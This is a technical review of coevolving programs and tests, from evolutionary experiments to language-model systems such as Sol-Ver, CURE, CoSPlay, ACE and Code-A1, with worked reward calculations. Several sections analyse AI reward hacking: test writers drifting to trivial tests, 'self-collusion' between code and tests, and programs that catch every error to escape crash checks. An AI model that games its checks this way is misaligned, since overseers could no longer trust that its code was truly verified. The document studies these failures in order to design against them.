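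Better tests did not help evolve a sorting program from scratch. A program that does nothing keeps all the original elements, and a program that writes the same number everywhere produces a list in order. Each fully satisfies one part of the specification, and small changes to either usually make it worse. The tests correctly marked both programs as wrong, but because programs received partial credit, most populations quickly settled on one of the two and stopped improving.

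The method also requires someone to write the specification. When Arcuri and Yao introduced it in *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification* (2007), they said this was usually easier than writing the code. In his thesis two years later, Arcuri said it might be harder. Work on evolving programs from specifications continued, and Błądek, Krawiec and Swan (2018) developed a method driven by counterexamples, meaning inputs that make a candidate program violate its specification.

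### Cycling

Even with a perfect anchor, programs and tests can chase each other without getting anywhere. Suppose a program has two bugs, A and B. The writer can fix only one of them at a time, and the grader can check for only one. The writer earns 1 if the program passes, and the grader earns 1 if it fails. Starting with a program that passes, each side in turn makes its best response to the other:

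| Step | Change | Bug fixed | Bug checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | A | A | Pass |
| 1 | Grader switches | A | B | Fail |
| 2 | Writer switches | B | B | Pass |
| 3 | Grader switches | B | A | Fail |
| 4 | Writer switches | A | A | Pass |

Step 4 is identical to the start, so the cycle repeats forever. Each switch raises the score of the side that makes it, but the program always has exactly one bug.

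The task with rows of cells produces cycles of this kind. In earlier experiments that Pagie and Mitchell describe, the tests alternated between rows of mostly 0s and rows of mostly 1s, while the rules alternated between always answering 0 and always answering 1. In one earlier study, the cycles persisted when the researchers continually mixed the population, but not when candidates stayed near their neighbours on a grid, because different types could then survive in different places. Hillis's grid may have protected his networks in the same way.

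An archive of old tests also ends the chase. In the two-bug game, the archive contains a test for each bug by step 1. If the writer's score is the average over the archive, fixing either bug earns 0.5, so the writer gains nothing by switching from one to the other.

The archive also gives an advantage to a better program, if one is possible. Suppose a longer program can fix both bugs but loses 0.1 for its length, as long programs did in Arcuri's work. On the current test alone, it scores 0.9, while a program that fixes only the bug being checked scores 1. Averaged over the archive, the longer program still scores 0.9, but the shorter one scores only 0.5.

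Arcuri reserved 40 of the 100 places in the test set for an archive. Rosin and Belew called an archive of past champions a "Hall of Fame". The Mistake Book in *Code-A1* is a recent version for language models.

However, an archive contains only what the opponents have already tried, so steady progress against it does not guarantee general ability. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which simulated predators and prey evolved with and without a Hall of Fame. With it, newer individuals were better at beating their ancestors' opponents, but in some circumstances they lost to individuals that had evolved without it.

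A population can also forget a good solution through random changes. In *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Benford and Lehre (2025) worked out when this happens to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. Suppose half of all possible pairings between the two populations are at the equilibrium, and selection raises this to 80% among the parents of the next generation. Mutation, the random alteration of copies, must then leave more than 62.5% (0.5/0.8) of the pairs unchanged, or the share will tend to fall below half. Benford and Lehre prove that when a general version of this condition holds, a large population will almost certainly keep the equilibrium for a very long time. If mutation is too strong, no such guarantee is possible, but too little mutation slows the search, so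 the right amount is hard to choose.

### Why scores cannot show progress

In the two-bug game, the writer's score alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely. But a level score could mean that both sides are improving at the same rate. If foxes and rabbits both become faster, the foxes may catch no more rabbits than before. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A rising score is also ambiguous, because the opponents may have become worse.

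Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless". Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, likewise distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure.

In 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, Cliff and Miller proposed a way to measure progress. At the end of a run, they took the best individual from every generation and matched it against the best opponent from its own generation and each earlier one. They displayed the results as a grid of light and dark squares. If progress is continuous, later individuals beat all the earlier opponents, most decisively the oldest, so the shading changes smoothly across the grid. If the populations cycle regularly, wins and losses alternate and form diagonal bands.

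The two-bug game shows why this works. The program at step 4 fixes bug A, so it passes the tests from steps 0, 3 and 4 but fails those from steps 1 and 2. A program that fixed both bugs would pass them all. The writer's current score would be 1 with either program.

Real grids are harder to read. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in published work, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan patterns as evidence of cycling. When Cartlidge and Bullock evolved rock-paper-scissors players, irregular cycling produced a tartan pattern, but so did random drift without competition.

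The method also compares individuals only with opponents from the same run, so, like an archive, it can't reveal faults that no opponent tested. An outside check, such as Arcuri's 10,000 tests, is more direct when one is available.

### Disengagement, over-specialisation and mediocre stable states

Disengagement does more damage in evolution than with GRPO. When every candidate has the same score, GRPO stops learning, but an evolutionary algorithm still has to select parents for the next generation. It selects them at random, and harmful mutations accumulate.

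Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, demonstrated this with two populations of 25 strings, each string starting as 100 zeros. The string with more 1s won each contest. Mutations produced a 1 in 75% of cases in one population, the parasites, and in 50% of cases in the other, the hosts. In a typical run, the parasites twice gained such a lead that they won every contest. Both populations then deteriorated towards the number of 1s that mutation alone would produce, 75 for the parasites and 50 for the hosts. The second episode lasted about 250 generations and ended only when a chance mutation closed the gap.

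Test writers often have a similar advantage. Cartlidge and Bullock point out that early in the evolution of sorting programs, it is easier to find a list that is hard to sort than a program that is hard to defeat.

Over-specialisation means becoming good against current opponents while losing general ability. In Pagie and Mitchell's experiment, the evolved tests exploited particular weaknesses in the rules, which pushed the rules beyond the simple shortcut. But they also found evidence that the same pressure could make good rules less general. A test set aimed at the latest weakness may leave out ordinary cases, so a program can get worse at those cases without losing reward.

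In a mediocre stable state, both sides settle at a poor level and neither gains from a small change. Suppose half the programs in the two-bug game fix A and half fix B, while half the tests check for A and half for B. Every program passes half the time, and none would gain by switching. The cycle has stopped, but every program still has a bug. This differs from collusion because the rewards are opposed, so the poor result doesn't benefit both sides.

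Cartlidge and Bullock produced such a state in a game where each parasite could present one of two challenges. They used resource sharing, a common technique that keeps a population varied by dividing the credit for beating an opponent among all that beat it. The hosts split into two groups of specialists, one for each challenge. Together they won about half their contests, but each host was extremely vulnerable to the challenge it had not specialised in. Hosts that could cope with both were possible, but none evolved.

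### Reduced virulence

The remedy that Cartlidge and Bullock propose for disengagement is to stop giving the highest reward to the tester that wins most often. They introduced it in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), by analogy with natural parasites, which may spread less well if they kill their hosts too quickly. With v for virulence, a tester's reward is

f = 2x/v − (x/v)²

Here x is the tester's number of wins divided by that of the most successful tester in the same generation, so the best tester always has x = 1. The reward is highest when x = v.

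| Wins relative to the best tester | Reward at v = 1 | Reward at v = 0.75 | Reward at v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At v = 1, more wins always bring more reward, as in Hillis's experiment. At v = 0.75, if the best tester wins every contest, it receives 0.89, while one that wins three quarters of its contests receives 1. Even this small difference could decide which testers became parents, because Cartlidge and Bullock compared five candidates at a time and chose the one with the highest reward. At v = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which has the same shape as the reward Jana and colleagues give a setter for middling difficulty.

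A tester that sometimes loses helps the other side learn, because its tests separate better programs from worse ones. In the contest over the number of 1s, setting virulence (v) to 0.75 kept the populations engaged throughout a typical run, and both reached a higher level than either would have reached alone. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the maximum-virulence run but lowered v to 0.75 at generation 250, the second long period of disengagement did not occur. The benefit held across a range of mutation rates. Disengagement was less likely with larger populations or more opponents per individual, so reduced virulence matters most when there are few contests.

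In the game with two challenges, maximum virulence led to cycling and occasional disengagement. When v was 0.5, the hosts became generalists that could handle either challenge. When Cartlidge and Bullock combined this setting with resource sharing, the hosts first split into specialists, as before, but later became generalists. Reduced virulence drew the parasites away from the mediocre state because their win rate there no longer earned the highest reward.

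Rewarding a tester for losing creates a risk of collusion. Cartlidge and Bullock say that values of v below 0.5 would encourage parasites and hosts to cooperate. They also looked for collusion at 0.5. If the parasites had been making things easy for the hosts, they should have become uniform and predictable, but they remained varied and difficult. This is encouraging, although the game was simple and an observer could easily recognize an easy opponent.

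The formula also can't restart a competition that one side has won completely. If every tester wins every contest, they all have x = 1 and receive the same reward, whatever v is. Reduced virulence has to act earlier, while some testers still lose.

The main difficulty is choosing v. If it is too high, the populations may disengage, and if it is too low, they can stay closely matched but stagnate below the best possible level because the testers no longer challenge their opponents enough. Cartlidge and Bullock concluded that v would generally have to change during a run, but in 2003 they had no successful way to adjust it automatically. Cartlidge's thesis the following year reported tests of a version that varies virulence during a run, including tests on sorting networks.

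## One model that writes both the code and the tests: Sol-Ver, CURE and CoSPlay

The tests that Hillis, Arcuri and Yao evolved were only inputs, and a fixed rule decided whether a program's output was correct. Most programming tasks come with no such rule, only a description in words. A language model can turn the description into tests with expected outputs, but some of those outputs will be wrong. If the same model also writes the program, it may make the same mistakes in both.

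### Keeping code and tests that agree

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, describe Sol-Ver, a system in which Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 trains on its own programs and tests. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads a random snippet of open-source code and invents a programming problem inspired by it. This produced 103,280 problems.
2. The model writes several programs for each problem.
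3. It writes test inputs, predicts the output for each one several times, and takes the most common prediction as the expected output.
4. A computer runs the programs on the tests. If at least one program passes every test, Sol-Ver assumes that the program and the tests are both correct.
5. The model trains on the accepted programs and tests, and then on pairs of good and bad examples.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the good example in a pair more likely relative to the bad one. For code, the bad examples are programs that failed the accepted tests. For tests, they are the other outputs the model predicted for the same input.

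Sol-Ver partly guards against trivial agreement between code and tests by selecting tests with varied expected outputs. If every expected output were "True", a function that always returns "True" would pass. Sol-Ver also selects tests that together exercise as many branches of the program as possible.

In the first round, the model wrote a program and tests that agreed for only 45% of the problems. Lin and colleagues tried requiring programs to pass at least one test instead of all of them. This increased the training data from 12,525 pairs to 25,525, but the trained model solved only 36.0% of MBPP problems, down from 38.6% before any training. When programs had to pass every test, the trained model solved 40.8%.

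### The gap between writing code and writing tests

Wang, Yang and colleagues argued that a model can often write good tests for problems it cannot yet solve. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 was worse at writing tests than at writing code. On MBPP, its programs passed all the human-written tests for 38.6% of problems, but its own test suites were entirely correct for only 18.6%. Part of the gap is because one wrong test makes a whole suite count as incorrect. When tests are counted individually, 37.6% of the model's tests were correct, and its programs passed 44.2% of the human-written tests.

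Letting the model reason first and take a majority vote raised the share of fully correct suites to 31.4%. Even these tests were a poor guide to which program was correct. When Lin and colleagues sampled several programs and used the tests to choose among them, accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 38.6% for the model's single most likely answer. This comparison puts the tests at a slight disadvantage, because the most likely answer tends to be better than a random sample.

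The next table shows how the model's scores changed over three rounds of training. The scores come from human-written tests, so mistakes shared by the model's own code and tests could not inflate them.

| Benchmark | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Problems solved | 38.6% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| MBPP | Outputs predicted correctly | 42.7% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
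| MBPP | Wrong programs accepted | 12.8% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Problems solved | 18.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Outputs predicted correctly | 20.1% | 37.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Wrong programs accepted | 20.8% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 18.6% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, but one of the model's tests also improved in later rounds. The task was to convert seconds to whole minutes, and the test's expected output for 3,781 seconds was 3 in round 1, 61 in round 2 and 63, the right answer, in round 3.

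The model became much better at predicting outputs, but its tests became only slightly better at catching wrong programs. Lin and colleagues summarise the relative gains as 19.63% for code and 17.49% for tests. The 17.49% matches the average fall in wrong programs accepted, not the rise in correct predictions.

### How a shared misreading survives

Suppose a task is "Remove the duplicated numbers from a list". The person who wrote it wants every copy of a repeated number removed, but the model usually assumes one copy should stay.

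| List | Intended answer | Model's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The model writes ten programs. Seven keep one copy of each repeated number, and three do what the author intended. The model then predicts the output for the input 1, 2, 2, 3 five times, and gives 1, 2, 3 four times and 1, 3 once. The majority vote makes 1, 2, 3 the expected output, so the seven programs pass and Sol-Ver accepts them.

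The three correct programs fail this test, so they can become bad examples in the DPO step. The correct output (1, 3) can become a bad example for test writing. Training then makes the model less likely to follow the intended reading, both when it writes code and when it writes tests.

Majority voting removes scattered errors but strengthens common ones. If a task has two possible readings and the model chooses the wrong one in 60% of single predictions, a majority vote over five predictions chooses it 68% of the time. Comparing different versions of the model may not help much either, because they probably share many misreadings. For round 3, Lin and colleagues required programs to pass tests from both the round-1 and round-2 models. On MBPP, this combination was 51.12% accurate, compared with 51.01% for the round-2 model alone.

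The share of programs that passed the model's own tests also rose from round to round, but it would rise too if the model repeated its mistakes more consistently.

### When more tests make the choice worse

Wang and colleagues built CURE (June 2025) on their argument about the ease of writing tests. Its design starts from a calculation of when a model's own tests can identify a correct program.

Suppose that a correct program competes with a wrong one, and the program that passes more tests wins. Each test is right with probability p_u. The correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. The wrong program passes a right test with probability p01 and a wrong test with probability p00. Each test then changes the correct program's lead in one of these ways:

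| Test | Wrong program | Probability | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Fails | p_u(1 − p01) | +1 |
| Right | Passes | p_u × p01 | 0 |
| Wrong | Passes | (1 − p_u)p00 | −1 |
| Wrong | Fails | (1 − p_u)(1 − p00) | 0 |

The average change per test is

μ = p_u(1 − p01) − (1 − p_u)p00

After m tests, the correct program's average lead is mμ, while random variation grows only with the square root of m. With enough tests, the correct program is therefore almost certain to win if μ is above zero, and the wrong program if μ is below zero.

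For example, if p_u = 0.6, p01 = 0.3 and p00 = 0.1, then μ = 0.42 − 0.04 = 0.38. A shared misreading might instead give p_u = 0.4, p01 = 0.5 and p00 = 0.9, so that μ = 0.20 − 0.54 = −0.34. Most of the tests are then wrong, and the wrong program usually passes them. The table gives the exact probabilities for both settings, and ties account for the rest.

| Number of tests | μ = 0.38: correct program leads | μ = 0.38: wrong program leads | μ = −0.34: correct program leads | μ = −0.34: wrong program leads |
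|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 4% | 20% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 3% | 12% | 71% |
| 16 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 3% | 94% |

With the shared misreading, going from one test to 16 cuts the correct program's chance of leading from 20% to 3%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that when μ is positive, the correct program leads with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8). This bound is very loose: for μ = 0.38 and 16 tests, it guarantees only 25%, while the true figure is 99.3%. Guaranteeing 99% would take 256 tests. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, whose sharper standard form would replace the 8 with a 2 and guarantee 69% with 16 tests. The sign of μ is informative, but the bound doesn't help much in deciding how many tests to write.

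Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, derive the same condition as a minimum share of right tests:

p_u > p00 / (1 − p01 + p00)

In the first example, more than 12.5% of the tests must be correct, so counting passes would work even if four out of five were wrong. Wrong tests do little harm when wrong programs rarely produce the outputs those tests check for. With the shared misreading, more than 64% of the tests must be correct.

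Wang and colleagues note that tasks with yes-or-no answers are also risky. A wrong test for such a task expects the opposite of the correct answer, so any program that is wrong on that input will pass it. If the program is wrong equally often on the inputs of right and wrong tests, then p00 = 1 − p01, and more than half the tests must be right.

The calculation assumes that a correct program always passes a correct test, which is false for tasks with several valid answers unless the test accepts all of them. It also compares only two programs. When the choice is among 16, a single wrong program that passes the wrong tests can be selected over the correct ones.

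The most doubtful assumption is that the tests are independent. A model that misreads a task is likely to misread it in most of its tests, so μ varies between tasks. Suppose μ is 0.38 on 80% of tasks and −0.34 on the rest. The average is positive, at 0.24, but writing more tests still makes the choice worse on the 20% of tasks where μ is negative.

### What CURE rewards

CURE trains one model to write both code and tests, and uses an estimate of μ to reward the tests. It trains on about 4,500 tasks from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Each task comes with ground-truth tests, whose answers are known to be correct. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests per task, and CURE runs every program on both the model's tests and the ground-truth tests.

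A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. The model's own tests do not affect it. A program that passes all the ground-truth tests counts as correct, and these labels determine the reward for each test the model wrote:

- If every correct program passes the test, it earns one point for each wrong program that fails it.
- If any correct program fails the test, it loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

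A simpler scheme would give a test 1 point if every correct program passes it and 0 otherwise. The next table compares the two schemes for a group of four correct and twelve wrong programs.

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, demanding input | 4 | 3 | 1 | +9 |
| Right answer, trivial input | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
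| Wrong answer that no program gives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer that seven programs give | 0 | 7 | 0 | −7 |

Under the simple scheme, a demanding test gets no more reward than a trivial one. The right answer is easier to work out for a trivial input, so training favours trivial tests. This would be gaming by the test writer rather than collusion, because an easy test does not increase the code writer's reward.

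Wang and colleagues found a mild version of this effect when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with each reward. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of right tests and 14.7% of wrong ones with the simple reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with CURE's. The simple reward produced more permissive tests, but they still rejected most wrong programs.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that CURE needs no reference solutions, but training still has an external check because both rewards depend on ground-truth tests. If the model misread the task about duplicated numbers, a ground-truth test with a repeated number would expose the mistake. The faulty programs would earn less, and the tests that accepted them would lose points if at least one program in the group was correct.

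Across five benchmarks, CURE raised the code accuracy of 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models by an average of 5.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also measured best-of-n accuracy, for which the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, then submits the program that passes the most tests. Best-of-n accuracy rose by 9.0 points, helped by a 37.8-point rise in the accuracy of the tests. Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length before answering and was already much better at coding, gained only one or two points in code accuracy on most benchmarks.

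Wang and colleagues also used the finished 4-billion-parameter model to write tests for training another model. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests. This is encouraging, but the test writer had learned from ground-truth tests, and it did not change during the run, so the two models could not adapt to each other.

CURE's model writes its tests from the task description alone. *Code-A1*, by a separate group (Wang and colleagues), argues that such tests miss bugs specific to a program, but that showing a model its own code encourages it to write trivial tests.

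### Tests with no expected output

Tests mislead when their expected outputs are wrong, so one alternative is to do without expected outputs. *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) uses one language model both to write programs and to look for inputs that break them. An input breaks a program if the program crashes or does not finish in time. Training encourages inputs that break some programs but not others and discourages inputs that break none. ACE discards inputs that break every program, since these may be invalid.

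Detecting a crash requires no answer key, but the absence of crashes is weak evidence that a program is correct. A program based on a misreading of the task about duplicated numbers can still run without crashing. A program could also catch every error and keep running, which Huang and colleagues identify as a reward hacking risk for future work to address.

*ACE* therefore also depends on ground truth. The execution outcomes that its abstract describes as the sole source of supervision include results on ground-truth tests. A program can enter the training data only if it passes at least 80% of these tests and survives at least 30% of the model's inputs.

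On CodeContests, a model trained with targeted inputs solved 34.8% of problems, against 30.7% with untargeted inputs. This suggests that learning to find crashes helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the full system scored 46.7% on the same benchmark in the paper's main results. It is also unclear whether *ACE* is better than CURE, because Huang and colleagues scored CURE's 4-billion-parameter model at 24.0% on CodeContests, whereas its developers reported 54.6%.

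### Breaking false agreement without ground truth

CoSPlay (May 2026) improves a set of programs and tests while the model is working on a problem, without using ground truth or training the model. A shared mistake can therefore spoil the answer to that problem, but it does not become training data.

The model first lists possible approaches to the problem and ways in which each might fail. From these ideas and from random inputs, it creates 16 programs and 16 tests. It predicts each expected output four times and keeps the test only if at least three predictions agree. CoSPlay then repeats these steps for up to five rounds:

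1. Replace programs that pass no tests.
2. Find the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass. Show the model this test and the programs that pass it, and ask for a new test that avoids the same suspicious agreement.
3. Find the test that the most programs pass, ignoring tests that all pass. Ask the model to repair the programs that fail it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or that none pass.

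If several programs are tied at the end, CoSPlay runs them on new inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and chooses one from the largest group.

The repair step worked well on a problem about a balance scale. The program added the reciprocals of the two weights on each side instead of the weights themselves, so it treated heavy weights as light. A test with weights of 10 and 10 on the left and 1 and 1 on the right exposed the error, and the model corrected the formula.

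Step 2 is meant to break false agreement. If two of the 16 programs share an unusual mistake with a test, few programs will pass that test, so CoSPlay is likely to replace it. This works only if the mistake is rare.

Suppose instead that 11 of the 16 programs misread the task about duplicated numbers and five are correct. One test wrongly expects 1, 2, 3 for the list 1, 2, 2, 3, and another correctly expects 5 for the list 4, 4, 5. Eleven programs pass the wrong test and five pass the correct one. If no other test has fewer passes, step 2 replaces the correct test. If no other test that divides the programs has more passes than the wrong one, step 3 asks the model to "repair" the five correct programs until they make the same mistake as the other 11. Choosing the largest group at the end then selects programs that make this mistake.

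Hu and colleagues give a proof that the largest group will be correct, given enough programs and inputs. But the proof treats the programs' outputs as independent, as if each program ran on its own random inputs. CoSPlay runs them all on the same inputs, so programs that share a misreading give the same outputs and form a single group, no matter how many inputs there are. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the largest group being wrong.

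### How well the internal signals work

In CoSPlay's experiments on four benchmarks, Hu and colleagues found that, on average, programs that passed more tests were more likely to be correct, as were tests that more programs passed. Correct programs also tended to fall into large groups with matching outputs, while most wrong programs were alone or in pairs. The separation was less clear on the hardest problems, which came from the programming contest site Codeforces. These averages can also hide individual problems where most programs share a mistake.

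The next table gives average results on the four benchmarks for 7-billion-parameter models. To compare the tests fairly, Hu and colleagues used each system's tests to choose among programs written by the same model, Qwen2.5 without further training. The final column gives each system's accuracy when it chooses among its own programs.

| System | Tests that are right | Accuracy choosing among Qwen2.5's programs | Accuracy choosing among its own programs |
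|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 14.6% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 with CoSPlay | 78.3% | 31.9% | 33.2% |
| CURE | 54.9% | 31.0% | 32.9% |
| CURE with CoSPlay | 78.3% | 33.4% | 38.6% |

CoSPlay raised Qwen2.5's performance to CURE's level without any training, but used a lot of computation. In a smaller experiment, it generated about 680,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 630 for a single direct answer.

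The table also shows that accurate tests are not always useful. CoSPlay's tests were right far more often than CURE's, but were only slightly better at identifying correct programs. One reason is that easy tests are often right, but a test that every program passes doesn't help choose between them. When Hu and colleagues stopped replacing such tests, the share of correct tests rose from 78.7% to 83.9%, but the accuracy of the final choice fell from 36.7% to 34.3%.

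Removing step 2, which tries to break false agreement, lowered the accuracy of the final choice to 35.0%. The step therefore helped modestly overall, although accuracy on CodeContests was slightly higher without it.

Without CoSPlay, writing more programs and tests did not reliably help the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy was 26.5% with 16 of each but 22.5% with 256 of each, about the same as with a single attempt. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 36.8% to 40.3%. A negative μ on more tasks for the weaker model would explain this difference, although having more programs also makes it more likely that a wrong program will match the wrong tests.

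CoSPlay could fail with weak models. On Codeforces problems, it reduced the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with *Absolute Zero* from 11.3% to 10.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to initial tests that are wrong too often for pass counts to be informative. The larger DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 39.3% to 50.0% on the same benchmark, but fell from 77.3% to 76.0% on the easier LiveBench. There was less to repair on LiveBench, and replacing tests and programs mostly added noise.

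## Separate models for code and tests: Code-A1

CURE's model writes its tests without seeing the programs they will run on. It might find more faults if it could read the programs first, but a model that reads its own code may also learn to write tests that the code will pass. Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University, who are not the group that developed CURE, built Code-A1 (March 2026) to let the test writer read the code without this risk. They train one model to write code, which earns reward when the code passes, and a second to write tests, which earns reward when the code fails.

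### Why a test writer might need to see the code

One task in the Code-A1 paper, threeSum, is to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The code model's early answer sorts the list and moves two pointers inwards from its ends. When it finds a match, it moves on without skipping equal numbers. For the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of 0, the only right answer is −2, 1, 1, but the program returns it more than once.

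The program passed all eight tests that came with the task and all eight that the test model wrote before training. One of those used the list 0, 0, 0, 0, which repeats a number but does not trigger the fault. After training, the test model wrote the list that exposes the fault, and all eight of its tests contained repeated numbers.

Anyone who reads the program can see that it doesn't skip equal numbers. A tester working from the description alone has to guess which inputs might matter. Writing tests with access to the code is called white-box testing, and writing them without it is called black-box testing. Huang and colleagues, who built *ACE*, make the related complaint that in earlier systems, once the code writer is moderately strong, the tests increasingly confirm correct code instead of exposing the remaining failures.

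Wang and colleagues see a dilemma in using one model to write both code and tests. The model writes generic tests if it can't see the code, but seeing the code allows what they call self-collusion. The model can then write trivial tests, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests.

### A training step

Both models in Code-A1 start as copies of the same Qwen2.5-Coder model, and the test model first learns the required format from examples. Training then uses 9,688 hard tasks from a dataset called KodCode, each with a reference solution. For each task, a step goes as follows:

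1. The code model writes eight programs.
2. The test model reads each program and writes eight sets of tests for it. Each set contributes five tests, and each test includes a prediction of the right output.
3. A computer runs every test input on the reference solution. It discards tests that cause an error or repeat another test in the set. If a predicted output is wrong, it substitutes the reference solution's output and keeps the test.
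4. It runs each program on the tests written for it, and on tests for the same task that earlier programs failed. These come from a record called the Mistake Book.
5. GRPO updates each model on its own reward. The test model learns only from the program whose eight test sets differ most in reward, so both models learn from eight attempts per task.

Step 3 stops the test model from winning with wrong tests. If a sorting test expects 1, 6, 9 for the input 6, 8, 1, the computer changes the expected output to 1, 6, 8, and a correct program passes. The test model also loses credit for the wrong prediction.

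The rewards depend on three shares. P is the share of new tests that the program passes, H is the share of Mistake Book tests it passes, and V is the share of new tests that were valid as the test model wrote them. The weight a, normally 0.5, sets how much validity counts relative to difficulty.

| Model | Reward with no past failures | Reward with past failures |
|---|---|---|
| Code | P | (H + P)/2 |
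| Test | aV + (1 − a)(1 − P) | aV + (1 − a)(H − P + 1)/2 |

Suppose a program passes half of the past failures and 80% of the new tests. The code model's reward is the average of the two, 0.65. If four of the five predicted outputs were right, the test model's reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.575.

Wang and colleagues include H in the test model's reward so that new tests earn a higher reward when they are harder than the old ones. But GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes H because the eight test sets in a group all belong to one program and have the same H. That leaves only a halved weight on difficulty. With a at 0.5, validity and difficulty count equally on a task with no past failures, but validity counts twice as much as difficulty once the task has an entry in the Mistake Book. This pushes the test model towards safer tests.

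### The Mistake Book

When a program fails a new test, the test enters the Mistake Book with a count of one. When the task comes up again, each failure adds one to the count and each pass subtracts one. When the count reaches zero, the test is considered mastered and is deleted.

The archives in evolutionary experiments had a similar purpose, but they kept old tests whether or not the current programs passed them. Code-A1 can delete a test while a minority of its programs still fail it, and after that only a new test can catch the same fault. This is a weaker safeguard against cycling, but it is hard to say whether the difference matters in practice because the training run was short. Its 111 steps covered the tasks about three times, so the Mistake Book first came into use at step 38 and affected most tasks only twice.

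### The collusion argument in algebra

The Code-A1 paper does not derive the collusion claim. The only work it cites there is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), which is about models tampering with their rewards. But the reward formulas are simple enough to check the claim directly. The analysis below is not from the paper.

With no past failures, adding the two rewards gives

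P + aV + (1 − a)(1 − P) = aV + (1 − a) + aP

The code side gains P and the test side loses (1 − a)P, for a net gain of aP. When a is above zero, a model therefore maximises the total with tests that are valid and easy to pass. If a is zero, the total is always 1 and easy tests bring no joint gain. The next table shows three cases with a at 0.5.

| Tests | Code reward | Test reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
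| Easy: all valid, program passes all | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Demanding: all valid, program passes half | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Demanding: 40% valid, program passes half | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Past failures weaken the incentive to write easy tests but don't remove it. The total becomes aV + (1 − a)/2 + (1 − a/2)H + aP/2, so for a given H, the advantage of easy tests over demanding valid ones falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

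The objection to this argument is that ordinary training doesn't maximise the total reward. GRPO compares test sets with other test sets and programs with other programs, and updates each role on its own reward. Demanding valid tests earn a test reward of 0.75, and easy ones earn 0.5. Training should therefore favour the demanding tests, even if the same model wrote the program and can read it.

The code role doesn't necessarily benefit from easy tests either. In the self-play baseline that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison, all the programs for a task run on the same tests, so the code role would learn nothing from tests that every program passes.

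Collusion can develop only if what the model learns in one role carries over to the other. Shared weights make that possible, but nothing in the formulas implies that the carry-over would favour easy tests. The model could equally carry over a better understanding of the tasks, which would improve both its code and its tests. The risk of collusion would be greater if a developer had the model write a program and its tests in one response and rewarded that response with the sum of the code and test rewards.

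With white-box testing, the code can influence the tests even when separate models write them. The test model in Code-A1 writes tests for each program after seeing its code, so the code model gains if something in the program, such as a misleading comment, leads to easier tests. Because the two models have opposed rewards, the test model loses reward when this happens and should learn to resist it. Separate weights alone would not give it that incentive.

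A test writer can also drift towards easy tests without help from the code writer. In the table's last row, the tests are demanding but the test model predicts only 40% of the outputs correctly, so it earns less than it would for easy tests. When a = 0.5, demanding tests earn more than easy ones only if the program fails a larger share of tests than the share of outputs the test model gets wrong. This is specification gaming by one learner, and it can happen just as easily when the test writer is a separate model.

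### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes and scored the code on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. The first two are enlarged versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and the third tests a wider range of programming tasks. The table gives the average percentage of correct programs.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
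| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Fixed tests from the dataset | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play without sight of the code | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

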